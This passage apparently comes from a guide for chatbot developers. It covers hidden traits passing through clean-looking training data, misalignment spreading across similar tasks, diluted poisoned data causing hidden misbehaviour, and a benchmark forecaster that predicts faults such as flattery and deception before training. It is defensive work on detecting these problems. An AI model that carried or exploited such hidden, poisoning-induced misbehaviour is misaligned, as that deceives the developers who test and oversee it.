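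Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and most of the experiments on hidden traits are too. Researchers deliberately gave a model a trait, often a favourite animal, and trained on far less varied data than a commercial developer would use. None of these experiments used dialogues from a critic-guided loop. They show that clean-looking data can change a model in unexpected ways, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary chatbot training.

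Some test prompts should closely resemble the training data in topic, format and system prompt, and others should reflect the settings where people will use the chatbot. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task, such as giving advice or tutoring, than to prompts on the same topic. Tests of a chatbot trained to give advice about sleep should therefore include requests for advice about money and health, as well as questions about sleep. Each prompt should also go to the original model and the chatbot trained on unfiltered first attempts, which helps separate the effects of the loop from those of fine-tuning in general.

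Developers should test the chatbot after training it on the full data mixture, not just on the new dialogues. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in small models, data that had little effect on its own could cause hidden misbehaviour when combined with clean data.

### Forecasting problems before training

Testing a trained model reveals a problem only after developers have paid for the training. Chen and colleagues tried to predict such problems from the data. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. They measured the faults by giving the models multiple-choice questions before and after training.

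Their forecaster uses a simple statistical model to turn four numbers into a probability. The first is a language model's rating, after reading part of the dataset, of how strongly it pushes towards the fault in question. The second is the highest such rating for any fault, which measures how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. The third is how often the fault appeared after training in earlier experiments, and the fourth is how often the model to be trained already shows it.

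The forecaster was tested on models and datasets that it hadn't seen. When it compared a randomly chosen case where the fault increased with one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability 80.1% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best of the 17 language models that Chen and colleagues asked directly achieved 65.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of case, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time.

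Faults increased in only about 22% of the original cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate whether or not faults increase, about 39% of its warnings and 89% of its forecasts of no increase would be correct. Without a forecast, the chance of no increase was already 78%.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to help a language model decide which conversations to remove. They tested this on 1,000 conversations from the public training set UltraChat that had already passed OpenAI's safety filter. On all four models, the edited data increased misaligned multiple-choice answers the least, though an ordinary filter tied with it on one model. The results were mixed when they compared the method with randomly deleting the same number of conversations.

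In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, misbehaviour increased by 0.09 with the forecast-based filter, 0.12 with the ordinary filter and 0.13 without filtering. The error bars for the forecast-based filter and no filtering overlapped, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The method has been tested only on datasets of about 1,000 examples. For now, a forecast can help developers choose which conversations to read and which faults to test for first, but it does not replace the tests, even when it predicts no problems.
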